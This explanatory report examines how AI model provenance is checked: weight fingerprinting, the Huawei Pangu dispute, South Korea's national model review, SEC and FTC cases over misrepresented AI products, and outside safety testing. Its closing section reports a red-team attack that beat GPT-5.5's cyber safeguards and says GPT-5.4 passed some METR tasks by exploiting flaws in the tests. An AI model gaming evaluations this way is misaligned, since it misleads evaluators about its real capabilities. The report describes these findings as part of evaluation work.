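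In a trial with 120 pairs, the tool found all 13 true parents and flagged none of the 107 unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, though, the real false-positive rate could still be nearly 3 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, checking one model against 37 unrelated ones would produce at least one false match about 31 per cent of the time, if the comparisons were independent.

The tool can also analyse merged models, which people make by averaging the weights of several others. In one merge with a published recipe, it recovered each parent model's share to within 0.011. This could help where a product combines the work of several companies.

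Other researchers have concentrated on models whose weights have been disguised, for example by reordering them. Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *AWM*, undo any reordering before comparing the weights, and they classified 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs without error. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions and don't change when its rows and columns are reordered.

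Someone who copies a model can also change its number of layers. According to *FNF*, the developers of Solar-10.7B started from the weights of Mistral-7B and expanded the model from 32 layers to 48. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool skips its layer-by-layer comparison when two models have different numbers of layers. They also acknowledge that attackers have beaten fingerprints that researchers had thought robust. They therefore combine several kinds of evidence, because disguising a copy may itself produce an unusual pattern. If two models have nearly identical singular values but almost no direct similarity, somebody may have shuffled the weights of a copy.

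### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. It is a "mixture of experts", a type of model that sends each token through only some of its many parallel sub-networks. Four days later, an online group called HonestAGI published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which alleged that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling", which means converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and continuing to train it.

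Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices, which control how the model relates parts of a text to each other. HonestAGI calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, layer by layer, which gave four curves for each model. It then measured the correlation between the two models' corresponding curves. The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

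HonestAGI had some supporting evidence. Several models with a known parent had nearly the same curves as that parent, including one that its developer had openly upcycled. The Huawei and Alibaba models also had similar curves in their feed-forward blocks, the other main part of each layer. Huawei's published code contained a 2024 copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost.

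Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had properly licensed and marked all open-source components. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (2025) reports that Huawei acknowledged drawing on other open-source code. That would explain the copyright notice, since a company can reuse another's code and still train its own weights.

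The 0.927 correlation is hard to interpret because HonestAGI gave no false-positive rate, and twelve models are too few to estimate one. Standard deviations tend to change gradually from layer to layer, so two unrelated curves with the same general shape can correlate strongly. HonestAGI's own figures show correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, including between models of different sizes, which is not far below 0.927. The paper also contains careless inconsistencies, such as giving Huawei's claimed training data as 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another.

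Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested the same measure in a study of more than 110 pairs of models. Scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for models of different sizes from the same series, which undermines treating the score as a smooth scale of relatedness. But the measure did give high scores to models that shared a base, the relationship HonestAGI alleged. The study's own measure separated the groups better. It uses almost the same quantity as the standard deviation when weights average close to zero, but averages the correlations over the feed-forward matrices as well as the attention matrices.

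The measure would also be easy to evade. Someone could double the weights of a layer's attention "value" matrix, along with any added constants, and halve the weights of the "output" matrix that follows it. The model's answers would stay the same, but two of the four curves would change. A low score would therefore have been poor evidence of independence.

On this evidence, the allegation was worth investigating but HonestAGI had not proved it. Bin Adil and Aamir use the same measure as one of their four kinds of evidence, so they evidently see some value in it. They also note that HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub and that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. Yet the weights of both models were public. Zhu and colleagues' second test, published months earlier, was better suited to the question, and Huawei's early checkpoints would have been better still. The test handles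 different architectures, and someone had already measured how it behaves on unrelated models.

### What a match leaves open

A match doesn't show which model came first. Zhu and colleagues' tests give the same result whether company A fine-tuned company B's model, B fine-tuned A's, or both started from a third company's. To establish the order, an investigator needs dated evidence, such as a hash deposited with an outside party during training.

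A high similarity score doesn't show that anyone did something wrong. Many developers publish weights so that others can build on them, and the licence determines what those others may do and whom they must credit. Naver's reuse of weights from Alibaba's Qwen became an issue in South Korea's 2026 review of its national models because of that programme's requirements, and a similarity score couldn't determine whether the reuse met them.

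A match also doesn't show how much work the later developer did. Suppose HonestAGI was right about Pangu's origin and Huawei also trained it on 13 trillion tokens. Huawei would then have done a very large training run of its own on top of Alibaba's. Pangu would be both derived from Qwen and trained by Huawei, but not trained from scratch.

The absence of a match is equally limited evidence. If A distilled B's model, it used only the model's answers and never held the weights. Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent if their starting weights were, and Bin Adil and Aamir describe distillation as invisible to such tests. Comparing the models' answers might reveal a resemblance, but it couldn't reliably distinguish distillation from fine-tuning or similar training data. B's API records could be more useful, since they might show an account sending millions of prompts.

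Investigators can also compare a model only with models they can obtain. If A started from a model that B had not released, a search of public models would find nothing.

Finally, weights don't show whose engineers trained them. If B trains a model from random weights on A's behalf, the tests should show that it is unrelated to every earlier model. A could then cite that result as evidence that it trained the model in-house, even though B trained it.

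## South Korea's review of who trained its national models

In January 2026, the South Korean government had to decide which of five publicly supported teams had trained their own AI models. Its reviewers had the teams' technical reports and training logs. One team was already responding to a public accusation of copying. The government eliminated Naver Cloud, a favourite to win, even though its scores were high enough to advance.

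### The contest and the definition

The Ministry of Science and ICT runs the contest, called the Independent AI Foundation Model project. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other developers can adapt. In August 2025, the ministry chose five consortia from 15 applicants, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. Each company named in that title led one consortium. The ministry supplied processors, data and funding, and planned to cut the number of teams to two by the end of 2026.

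The entrants were consortia, so confirming that a team trained its own model doesn't show which member's engineers did the work. NC AI's consortium, for instance, included ETRI, a government-funded research institute.

The ministry's call for bids defined an independent model as a domestic one that "carries out everything from model design to pre-training" (Digital Today's translation), not one made by fine-tuning a foreign model. The Korean weekly 주간경향's *‘기술 자립’서 뒤집힌 경쟁판…소버린 AI, 2차전 관건은* adds that the model had to be free of licensing issues with other companies' models. For the review, the ministry split this definition into three parts.

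Under the technical part of the review, a team was supposed to design its own architecture, gather its own data and do all the training itself. It could use open-source components only if it first initialised the weights, which means discarding any values learned elsewhere. Koreans use the English phrase "from scratch" for this kind of development.

The policy part required each team to be able to develop and improve its model at any time and to run it without outside interference. The ministry was worried about leaks of state secrets and threats to national security. The ethical part required teams to follow licences and disclose what they had drawn on.

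A team that used another company's weights under a permissive licence could therefore pass the policy part and fail the technical one.

### The accusation against Upstage

On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had found that some of the two models' layer-normalisation weights were 96.8 per cent similar, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The ministry was about to begin its evaluation. If Ko was right, Upstage had broken the from-scratch rule.

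The next day, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a public session for about 70 people from industry and government, and about 2,000 others watched live. Digital Today reports that he presented training logs, checkpoints and several arguments, some stronger than others.

One of Kim's arguments was that the disputed normalisation layers made up only about 0.0004 per cent of the model. The figure is right. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists 48 layers with a hidden size of 4,096, and layers of this type normally have two lists of normalisation weights each. That makes 48 × 2 × 4,096 = 393,216 weights out of 102.6 billion. But Kim also said that the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different from other models, which doesn't follow from the figure. He would have needed to compare those weights too.

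He was on firmer ground in saying that unrelated models also score highly on Ko's measure.

Kim also compared the tokenizers, which split text into tokens. The two models shared about 80,000 tokens, which is 41 per cent of Solar's vocabulary of 196,000 and 53 per cent of GLM's vocabulary of about 150,000. Both figures are below the 70 per cent that Kim said was typical of related tokenizers. This is reasonable evidence that Upstage built its own tokenizer, but weaker evidence about the rest of the model, since a company can replace a tokenizer and keep most of the weights.

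Upstage conceded that its published code for running the model included parts of an open-source codebase, and it corrected the licence notice. In its technical report, dated 5 January, Upstage also acknowledged keeping parts of its design close to GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Upstage's model sends each token to 8 of 128 "experts" (parallel sub-networks), plus one that every token uses. Copying a published design can make two models look alike even if neither contains the other's weights.

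On 3 January, Ko apologised and said he had gone public before doing further checks because the model was a matter of national discussion. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* accepts that a high score means little without scores for other pairs of models to compare it with.

Ko's apology removed the main evidence against Upstage, but it isn't evidence that Upstage trained the model from scratch. The logs and checkpoints are evidence of that, though the press accounts only describe Kim presenting them and don't mention an outsider using them to repeat part of the training.

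The technical report gives enough detail for a rough check of whether Upstage could have completed the training run it claimed. Upstage had 480 Nvidia B200 processors and planned to train on 20 trillion tokens in three months. The model uses 12 billion weights for each token, so training on the 19.7 trillion tokens Upstage prepared would take about 6 × (12×10^9) × (19.7×10^12) = 1.4×10^24 operations. Over 90 days, each processor would need to do about 3.8×10^14 operations a second, roughly a sixth of the chip's advertised speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The schedule was therefore realistic, though that doesn't show that the run took place.

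### The January review

The ministry announced its results on 15 January. Benchmark tests counted for 40 points, expert assessment for 35 and user assessment for 25. Ten outside experts from industry, universities and research institutes read each team's technical report and training logs. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. On points alone, only NC AI would have been eliminated, but the ministry also excluded Naver Cloud for failing the independence requirement.

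| Part of the definition | Minimum the ministry described | What it found in January |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Initialise the weights, then train them | Naver Cloud failed; the other teams met the requirement |
| Policy | Freedom to develop and run the model without outside control | No licensing problem with Naver's borrowed components |
| Ethical | Follow licences and disclose references | Criticism of Upstage and SK Telecom over references, but not enough to fail them |

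Naver had entered its HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think model. The problem was its encoders, which turn images or sound into numbers a language model can process. Naver had used unmodified encoder weights from Alibaba's Qwen, according to the ministry's account in Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation... "Independence" to Be Scrutinized Further* (2026). The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said Naver had disclosed this in its own technical report.

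In the briefing published as Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026), Ryu described the weights as "frozen", meaning that Naver's training did not update them. But Naver reports in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) that it kept the vision encoder unfrozen throughout training so that the encoder could learn Korean landmarks and printed text. A companion report on a smaller model, *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), describes an unfrozen vision encoder and a frozen audio encoder. The ministry may have had both models in mind, since Ryu referred to video and audio encoders.

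The ministry's finding decided the case, and Naver would probably have failed even if it had fine-tuned the encoder. Fine-tuning starts from someone else's learned weights, and according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, Ryu said teams had to "completely reset the weights" and rebuild them with their own data. But he also said at the briefing that external encoders were common and that the issue "in this case" was the lack of any update. A company could easily have taken that to mean fine-tuning was enough.

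Although Naver was excluded, it seems to have done most of the training itself and taken one part of the model from Alibaba. Naver's report describes four stages of pre-training, the first of which used 6 trillion tokens. For a model with 32 billion weights, that stage alone comes to about 1.2×10^24 operations, or roughly four-fifths of the estimate for Upstage's full run.

Naver later explained that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one was a small part of the model, but the ministry did not consider this because it arrived too late. Ryu said Naver had not asked about the encoders in advance and had written only after the controversy began. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the evaluation was already under way by then, but in Inven Global's transcript Ryu says it had finished.

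I expect the explanation made little difference to the technical finding, because owning another encoder doesn't change what was in the submitted model.

It is more relevant to control, because a company with its own encoder could stop using Alibaba's. Naver accepted the decision and said it would not try to rejoin.

The episode also raised doubts about how clear the rule had been. The ministry said it had included examples in its guidelines and explained the definition at information sessions. Yet Ryu acknowledged, in ZDNet Korea's *정부, 'K-AI' 2차 평가 재정비…"프롬 스크래치·오픈소스 기준 손본다* (2026), that the project had started without every criterion settled. Separately, an unnamed AI executive told 서 and 박, in *[독자성 함정 빠진 국가대표 AI]독자성 VS 성능…딜레마 빠진 정부③* that many of Korea's language-model experts already worked for the competing consortia, so somebody should check that the technical reviews were unbiased.

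### The second evaluation

The ministry reopened the vacant place, and a consortium led by the start-up Motif Technologies won it in February. All four teams then submitted new models. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry eliminated Motif on 18 August and advanced the other three. Ryu said Motif had scored lower on usability, and the ministry didn't exclude any team over independence.

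Ten outside experts again checked for a minimum standard of independence on technical, policy and ethical grounds. Three came from industry, five from universities and two from research institutes, according to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026). In January, the ministry had promised to consider awarding points based on how much of the training a team did itself. In August, it said it had raised the points for independence checks and usability from 10 to 15, but it gave no separate score for independence.

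Upstage's new entry was an awkward case for the from-scratch rule. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company copied 5.69 billion of the new model's 250 billion weights from its first Solar Open model and started the other 97.7 per cent from random values. A rule that teams must initialise the weights, read literally, would exclude this model too. Passing the model makes sense if the rule is meant to exclude other organisations' weights, since Upstage reused its own.

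On that reading, the second check depends on the first, because the copied weights included the normalisation layers at the centre of the January dispute. If the first model had contained Zhipu's weights, the second could have inherited some of them.

Upstage's experiment also shows why a component's share of the weights is a poor measure of its importance. In a test on a slightly smaller version, a model with the copied weights reached a given error after 12.6 billion tokens, while one starting entirely from random weights needed 21.5 billion. Copying under 3 per cent of the weights therefore saved about 40 per cent of the early training. Naver pointed out that its borrowed encoder was a small part of the model, but one can infer little from that about how much training came with it.

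A separate dispute was about help from outside companies. Industry sources said that AfterQuery, a US data company, had approached the teams with data and methods for raising particular benchmark scores. The ministry asked the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the firm found no evidence of memorised tests or overfitting. But it received only the models' answers, as an industry source pointed out in 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*, and answers can't show who supplied the training data. According to Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026), Ryu said, without describing the evidence, that the expert review had also found no unfair technical support.

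### An official's Upstage shares

Ha Jung-woo, a former Naver researcher, was the senior presidential secretary for AI policy from June 2025 to April 2026. He owned Upstage shares when he took office, two months before the ministry selected the company for the project. Han Dong-hoon, who defeated Ha in a parliamentary by-election in June 2026, called this a serious conflict of interest, according to The Korea Times' *Upstage faces IPO uncertainty amid ex-presidential secretary's shareholding controversy*. Han also objected to the 560 billion won (about $370 million) that a government-backed fund invested in Upstage.

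Upstage replied that Ha had earned the shares as an adviser from 2021, with Naver's approval, and that they were handled according to standard procedures. After entering office, Ha returned 4,444 shares he had not yet earned to Kim for 100 won each and put the other 5,556 in a blind trust, which keeps the owner from managing them. A lawyer close to Han questioned the low price and suggested that Ha might later reclaim the returned shares.

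Han complained about Upstage's selection and funding, not about the finding that it had trained its own model. However, Ha publicly welcomed the "clean resolution" of the plagiarism dispute in January, before the ministry announced its decision. His statement gives outsiders another reason to want to see what the ten experts relied on, though it is not evidence that he influenced them.

### What outsiders can check

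The ministry became more open about scores during 2026, but not about its independence check. It withheld company scores on 18 August, then named the leader in each category two days later after criticism, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). On 27 August it released the totals: 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif, according to 이 (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*. None of these figures shows how close any team came to failing the independence check or whether the experts disagreed.

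The ministry has not published the log files either. Outsiders know that experts read them, but not how complete they were or whether anyone compared them with checkpoints. The ministry leased processors for the teams, so it could probably have obtained usage records too, but it mentions only the technical reports and logs in its public description of the January review.

The review showed that the ministry would enforce its rule against a strong competitor. It is much weaker evidence that the experts could detect borrowed weights a team had concealed, because Naver had disclosed its encoders. A team that left borrowed encoders out of its report might have passed, unless the experts found evidence of them in the logs. The penalty may also encourage future entrants to disclose less.

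If a team has released its model's weights, outsiders can test the model's lineage without the ministry's help. Such tests could strengthen or undermine the finding that Solar Open did not come from GLM-4.5-Air. They would not show whether a team could repeat its training without outside help, which the policy part of the definition requires.

They also would not show how much a model learned from other companies' models through its training data. In the later phases of pre-training for the first Solar Open model, up to 64 per cent of the data was synthetic. Upstage says that only open models generated it, presumably including some from other developers. The ministry's finding that Upstage started from random weights and did all the training itself could therefore be true even if other organisations' models wrote much of the text.

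## Investigations that compared companies' claims with their records

The Korean reviewers worked mainly from what the teams submitted. An investigator with legal powers can also demand records that a company would rather keep private, including ones that contradict its public account. Two US agencies have published such cases about AI products: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on selling shares, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers.

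### What legal powers add

Once SEC staff have a formal order of investigation, they can subpoena documents and make people testify under oath. Federal prosecutors can do the same through a grand jury, and the FTC can issue civil investigative demands. If a company refuses to comply, the agency can ask a court to compel it.

Buyers can get only the records their contracts allow, whereas investigators with subpoena power can demand them directly from the supplier, the cloud company or the bank. Investigators can therefore compare B's copy of a licence with A's. Journalists depend on leaks and willing witnesses. These can reveal a great deal, as TIME's documents on Sama did, but a leak contains only what the source had access to.

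Internal messages are especially useful because their writers seldom expect an outsider to read them. Unlike a contract, they can show what an executive knew on a particular day. Operating data can show how often a person did work the software was supposed to do. Sworn testimony helps explain both, for instance by establishing what a company meant by "automated".

The penalties for lying also make the evidence more reliable. A manager may lose a contract for giving a customer a falsified timesheet, but may go to prison for giving one to a federal investigator.

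### What the law forbids

A company may license its technology from somebody else and sell it under its own name. But US securities law forbids it to raise money with statements that are false or misleading about a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. Leaving out a fact can also break the law if that makes the rest of the statement misleading.

The SEC can choose to bring a case under section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which requires it to show only negligence. To prove fraud under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, it must show that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly.

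These rules long predate the current AI industry. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) compares the AI cases with the SEC's 2018 action against the blood-testing company Theranos. The SEC alleged that Theranos had raised more than $700 million by promoting its own analyser while processing most samples on modified commercial machines. Theranos and its founder settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

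Consumer law works in a similar way, but the false claim has to mislead customers rather than investors.

### The Presto order

Presto Automation earned most of its revenue from tablets that let restaurant customers pay at the table. In 2021 it was preparing to go public by merging with a listed shell company, and it wanted investors to see it as an AI business. Its flagship AI product, Presto Voice, took spoken orders at drive-throughs. The SEC's order of 14 January 2025, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, describes what the product relied on.

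Presto had no voice technology of its own ready for restaurants in 2021. Shortly before announcing the merger that November, it obtained a licence to install another company's system in Presto Voice units. The order mostly calls this company "Supplier A", but also identifies it as Hi Auto. Until September 2022, Hi Auto owned and operated the voice technology in every unit Presto had commercially deployed. In the merger filings, Presto described the technology with phrases such as "our technology" and "Presto's speech recognition technology".

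Presto began developing its own system in early 2022 and started installing it in September. The software turned a customer's speech into text and displayed it to a worker elsewhere, often in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the software read back a confirmation. This version couldn't process any order without a worker. A later version, piloted from June 2023, completed some orders by itself, but workers still entered about 70 per cent of all orders.

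Presto nevertheless claimed in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. It also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 per cent, but these counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If overseas workers entered all the orders in a batch of 100 and restaurant staff stepped in on five, the non-intervention rate would be 95 per cent, even though the software completed no orders alone.

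The order describes much of its evidence but does not cite a document for every finding, so some of the matches below are inferences.

| What Presto told investors | What the SEC found | Records that bear on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| The voice product used "our technology" | Hi Auto owned and operated the technology in every deployed unit until September 2022 | The licence from Hi Auto, and Presto's October 2023 annual report |
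| Presto Voice eliminated human order taking | Workers entered every order on Presto's first version and about 70% on the later one | Executives' messages from January 2022, and Presto's filings of November and December 2023 |
| Presto Voice completed 95–99% of orders automatically at its largest customer | The rates covered only restaurant staff, and for Hi Auto's units they came from Hi Auto, unchecked by Presto | Investor presentations, and executives' messages from October 2022 and January 2023 |

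The messages show that Presto's managers understood the problem. In October 2022, a senior executive warned colleagues not to quote an "automation rate" to customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023, another objected that Presto was telling investors about 95 per cent accuracy without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". A restaurant owner testing a unit would probably have heard a quick, accurate reply and had no reason to suspect that a worker in Manila was involved.

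Presto knew much less about its supplier, Hi Auto. Its executives understood that people supported Hi Auto's system "to some extent", but did not know in detail how much human work the results required. Even an honest reseller could therefore repeat a supplier's figures without knowing how much they depended on human work.

### Why naming the supplier once was not enough

In a press release of 10 January 2022, Presto mentioned developing the product "in partnership with" Hi Auto, but also referred many times to Presto's own solution and technology. Every unit then in use ran on Hi Auto's system, and Presto was only beginning to develop one of its own. A reader of the release could reasonably have concluded that the two companies had built the system together.

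The SEC objected that Presto had not told investors, in either its press release or the limited disclosures in some filings, what Hi Auto did or how far Presto depended on it. According to the order, staff at an investment bank analysed one of Presto's filings in August 2023 and still had to ask whether the supplier provided the underlying AI, whether Presto could go on serving its largest voice customer if the supplier left, and whether there was any customer for whom Presto owned all the underlying technology.

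In its annual report of 11 October 2023, Presto finally named the supplier and explained that the supplier's technology powered the units at that customer's restaurants. Presto took longer to correct its disclosures about human workers. In November, it reported that over 70 per cent of orders needed a human agent. In December, it clarified that this figure applied only to the few locations piloting the newest version, and that at most others it was 100 per cent.

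Presto made all these disclosures after learning of the investigation. It settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, but it had already conceded most of the underlying facts in its filings. That makes the order stronger evidence than an ordinary settlement, although no court tested the findings. They don't bind anyone else, including Hi Auto.

The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the securities laws and imposed no fine. In the order, it cites Presto's financial condition, remedial steps and cooperation, which included voluntary meetings and factual summaries. A shorter summary by the SEC (2025) mentions only the cooperation and remedial steps. The order doesn't show whether the SEC obtained any of the evidence by subpoena.

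The lack of a fine is weak evidence of the strength of the case. In 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had advertised AI capabilities they did not have, according to Quinn Emanuel. As far as the settlements show, neither firm was accused of passing off a supplier's system as its own or had Presto's financial problems.

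The SEC's order doesn't establish who trained the models. The SEC found that Hi Auto owned and operated the technology, but Hi Auto might have trained its speech models itself or built on somebody else's. The SEC also accepted that Presto's later system was "proprietary" without explaining what it was built from. It didn't need to settle either point to show that "our technology" was misleading.

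### The charges against Nate's founder

Albert Saniger founded Nate, a start-up whose shopping app was supposed to complete purchases on any retailer's website. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors in New York accused him, in parallel cases, of presenting human work as automation. He has pleaded not guilty, and the claims described below are allegations.

The SEC's (2025) complaint compares what Saniger told investors with what Nate's staff told him. In February 2020, a prospective investor asked how often a human had to intervene. Saniger allegedly replied that the automation succeeded 93 to 97 per cent of the time, or over 99 per cent for the company's target users. The SEC alleges that contract workers, many of them overseas, were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time.

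According to the complaint, an employee confirmed to Saniger on Slack on 11 June 2021 that Nate's automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million that month, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

If authentic, the Slack message is strong evidence about June 2021. It is weaker evidence about the investor's question 15 months earlier, and there the SEC relies on regular updates that engineers gave Saniger. Saniger also qualified his reply to the investor, which covered "the automation piece only" and assumed that Nate's users represented the entire world. The SEC argues that the reply still implied most purchases needed no human, and a jury may have to decide whether that reading is fair.

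In one of the alleged demonstrations, an investor's employee used the app to buy something, and the purchase appeared to work. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' orders promptly. A successful purchase would look the same to the customer whether software or a person had made it, so a product test alone can't show which one did.

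Interviews with Nate's staff might not have helped either, because Saniger allegedly told the automation engineers not to discuss the state of the AI with other employees. The Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* adds that he restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and described the figures as a trade secret. An investor who had insisted on seeing that dashboard could have learned more from it than from repeated test purchases.

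The prosecutors also allege that Saniger acquired AI technology from a third party and hired data scientists to develop it. The alleged offence is telling investors that the app worked through Nate's proprietary AI when people were placing the orders, not acquiring the technology. In late 2021, Nate added simple bots, which Saniger had previously told investors it did not use.

The SEC has charged Saniger under provisions that require knowing or reckless conduct, as well as under section 17(a). White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* contrasts his case with an earlier settlement over similar facts, evidently Presto's, which was based on negligence and involved no fine. The two criminal counts against Saniger, securities fraud and wire fraud, each carry up to 20 years in prison.

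MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that the court released the former CEO on a $250,000 bond and allowed him to live in Spain. According to Quinn Emanuel, as of June 2026, pretrial motions were due in September and a status conference was set for 5 November. The firm called it the first case about AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of settling. The criminal case was apparently still unresolved in late 2026.

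### An AI detector that students had trained

The FTC's case against Workado depended more directly on who had trained a model. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, advertised it as 98 per cent accurate, and claimed to have trained it on blogs, Wikipedia and essays.

In its April 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that Workado "did not build, train, or fine tune" the model. Students in Norway had developed it for an undergraduate thesis and published it on Hugging Face. They trained it to recognise machine-written academic text, and Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes the FTC's allegation that the training data consisted of scholarly abstracts. In independent testing on general text, the model was right only 53 per cent of the time.

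The students' model was public, so an outsider who knew that Workado was using it could have checked much of this without a subpoena. Connecting the product to the model was the hard part. Once the FTC had made that connection, the model's origin helped explain both the false training claim and the poor accuracy.

Workado settled the allegations. The FTC says the final order bars the company from making claims about the accuracy of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The agency's main concern was whether the detector worked as advertised. If the students' model had been 98 per cent accurate on ordinary text, Workado's failure to credit them might never have led to a federal complaint.

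### When investigators step in

Such evidence often becomes public only after the people who needed it have spent their money. The Presto order came more than three years after the first misleading statements, and Nasdaq had already suspended trading in the company's shares. Nate dissolved more than two years before the SEC charged its founder, and as of July 2025 the agency had not yet managed to serve him with the complaint in Spain (Holland & Knight, 2025).

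The SEC seems to have nearly missed the deadline for part of the Nate case. US law generally gives it five years to seek a civil penalty. The first investment described in the complaint arrived on 27 March 2020, and the SEC sued five years and 13 days later. Saniger had agreed to extend the deadline by two weeks, which would have left the SEC about a day to spare on that investment.

SEC cases about AI claims are also rare. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions on all subjects in the year to September 2026, fewer than the year before, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) counts none focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September. Two involved trading platforms or bots that allegedly did not exist, and the third concerned a start-up's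 claims about its revenue, valuation and customers. None was about who had developed a working model.

More cases about misattributed work may not follow soon, even though the SEC's enforcement director promised in October 2026 to act on inaccurate AI disclosures. National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) argues that the main question has moved from whether companies exaggerate their use of AI to whether they explain their enormous AI spending. Because agencies choose which companies to pursue, a handful of cases can't show how common false claims of in-house development are.

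These laws apply only where somebody misleads investors or customers. The SEC doesn't have to prove that a particular investor lost money, and the Presto order contains no calculation of loss. But the SEC does need a link to the sale of securities or to a company's reporting duties. If A falsely claimed in a research paper to have trained B's model, but didn't use the claim to sell shares or a product, neither agency would have an obvious case.

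### Claims about safety testing

None of the cases above concerned red-teaming or safety evaluation, but the same laws could in principle apply. Suppose A raises money by claiming that C independently tested its model, when A's own staff ran the tests and wrote the report. Investigators could compare the claim with C's contract, the access logs and the drafts of the report. They would also have to show that the claim mattered to investors, which is probably harder than showing that investors cared whether an app worked.

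A dispute over computer-security audits suggests what such a case might involve. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies show they meet security standards, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Delve denied this, saying that it had supplied only standard templates and that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions. The accusation is not a legal finding. To test it, an investigator would need the auditors' working papers as well as the signed reports, because the papers should show which tests the auditors did themselves.

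## What developers and evaluators disclose about who tested a model

Outsiders rarely see an evaluator's working papers. They have the developer's account of the tests, usually in a model report or "system card" released with the model, and sometimes a report by the evaluator. When a developer writes that an outside organisation assessed its model, that organisation might have spent weeks on its own experiments or only commented on the developer's.

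### Five roles in one test

A developer can hold several roles in a test that it describes as external. It therefore helps to ask who designed the test, who ran it, who supplied the model and computing power, who wrote up the result, and who could block publication.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work by outside testers and experts. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early version of the model. In a methodology review, OpenAI runs the experiments and outsiders comment on them. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their field and fill in surveys, which OpenAI uses in its assessment.

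OpenAI was the performing organisation for the tests of gpt-oss, its open-weight models. It fine-tuned the models itself to find out how dangerous somebody else could make them that way. Outside assessors recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. It argued that few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure to run such experiments. That is a fair reason for the arrangement, but the assessors could judge only what OpenAI showed them.

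Outside teams may also depend on the developer's materials. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute red-teamed GPT-5.5 and found a single attack pattern that beat its safeguards against helping hackers. OpenAI had supplied the harmful requests, and the institute used OpenAI's Codex to build its attack software. The successful attack is strong evidence that the safeguards could fail, but a failed attack would have been weaker evidence of safety because OpenAI had chosen the requests.

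Whoever writes up the result also influences it. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting flaws in them, and excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours.

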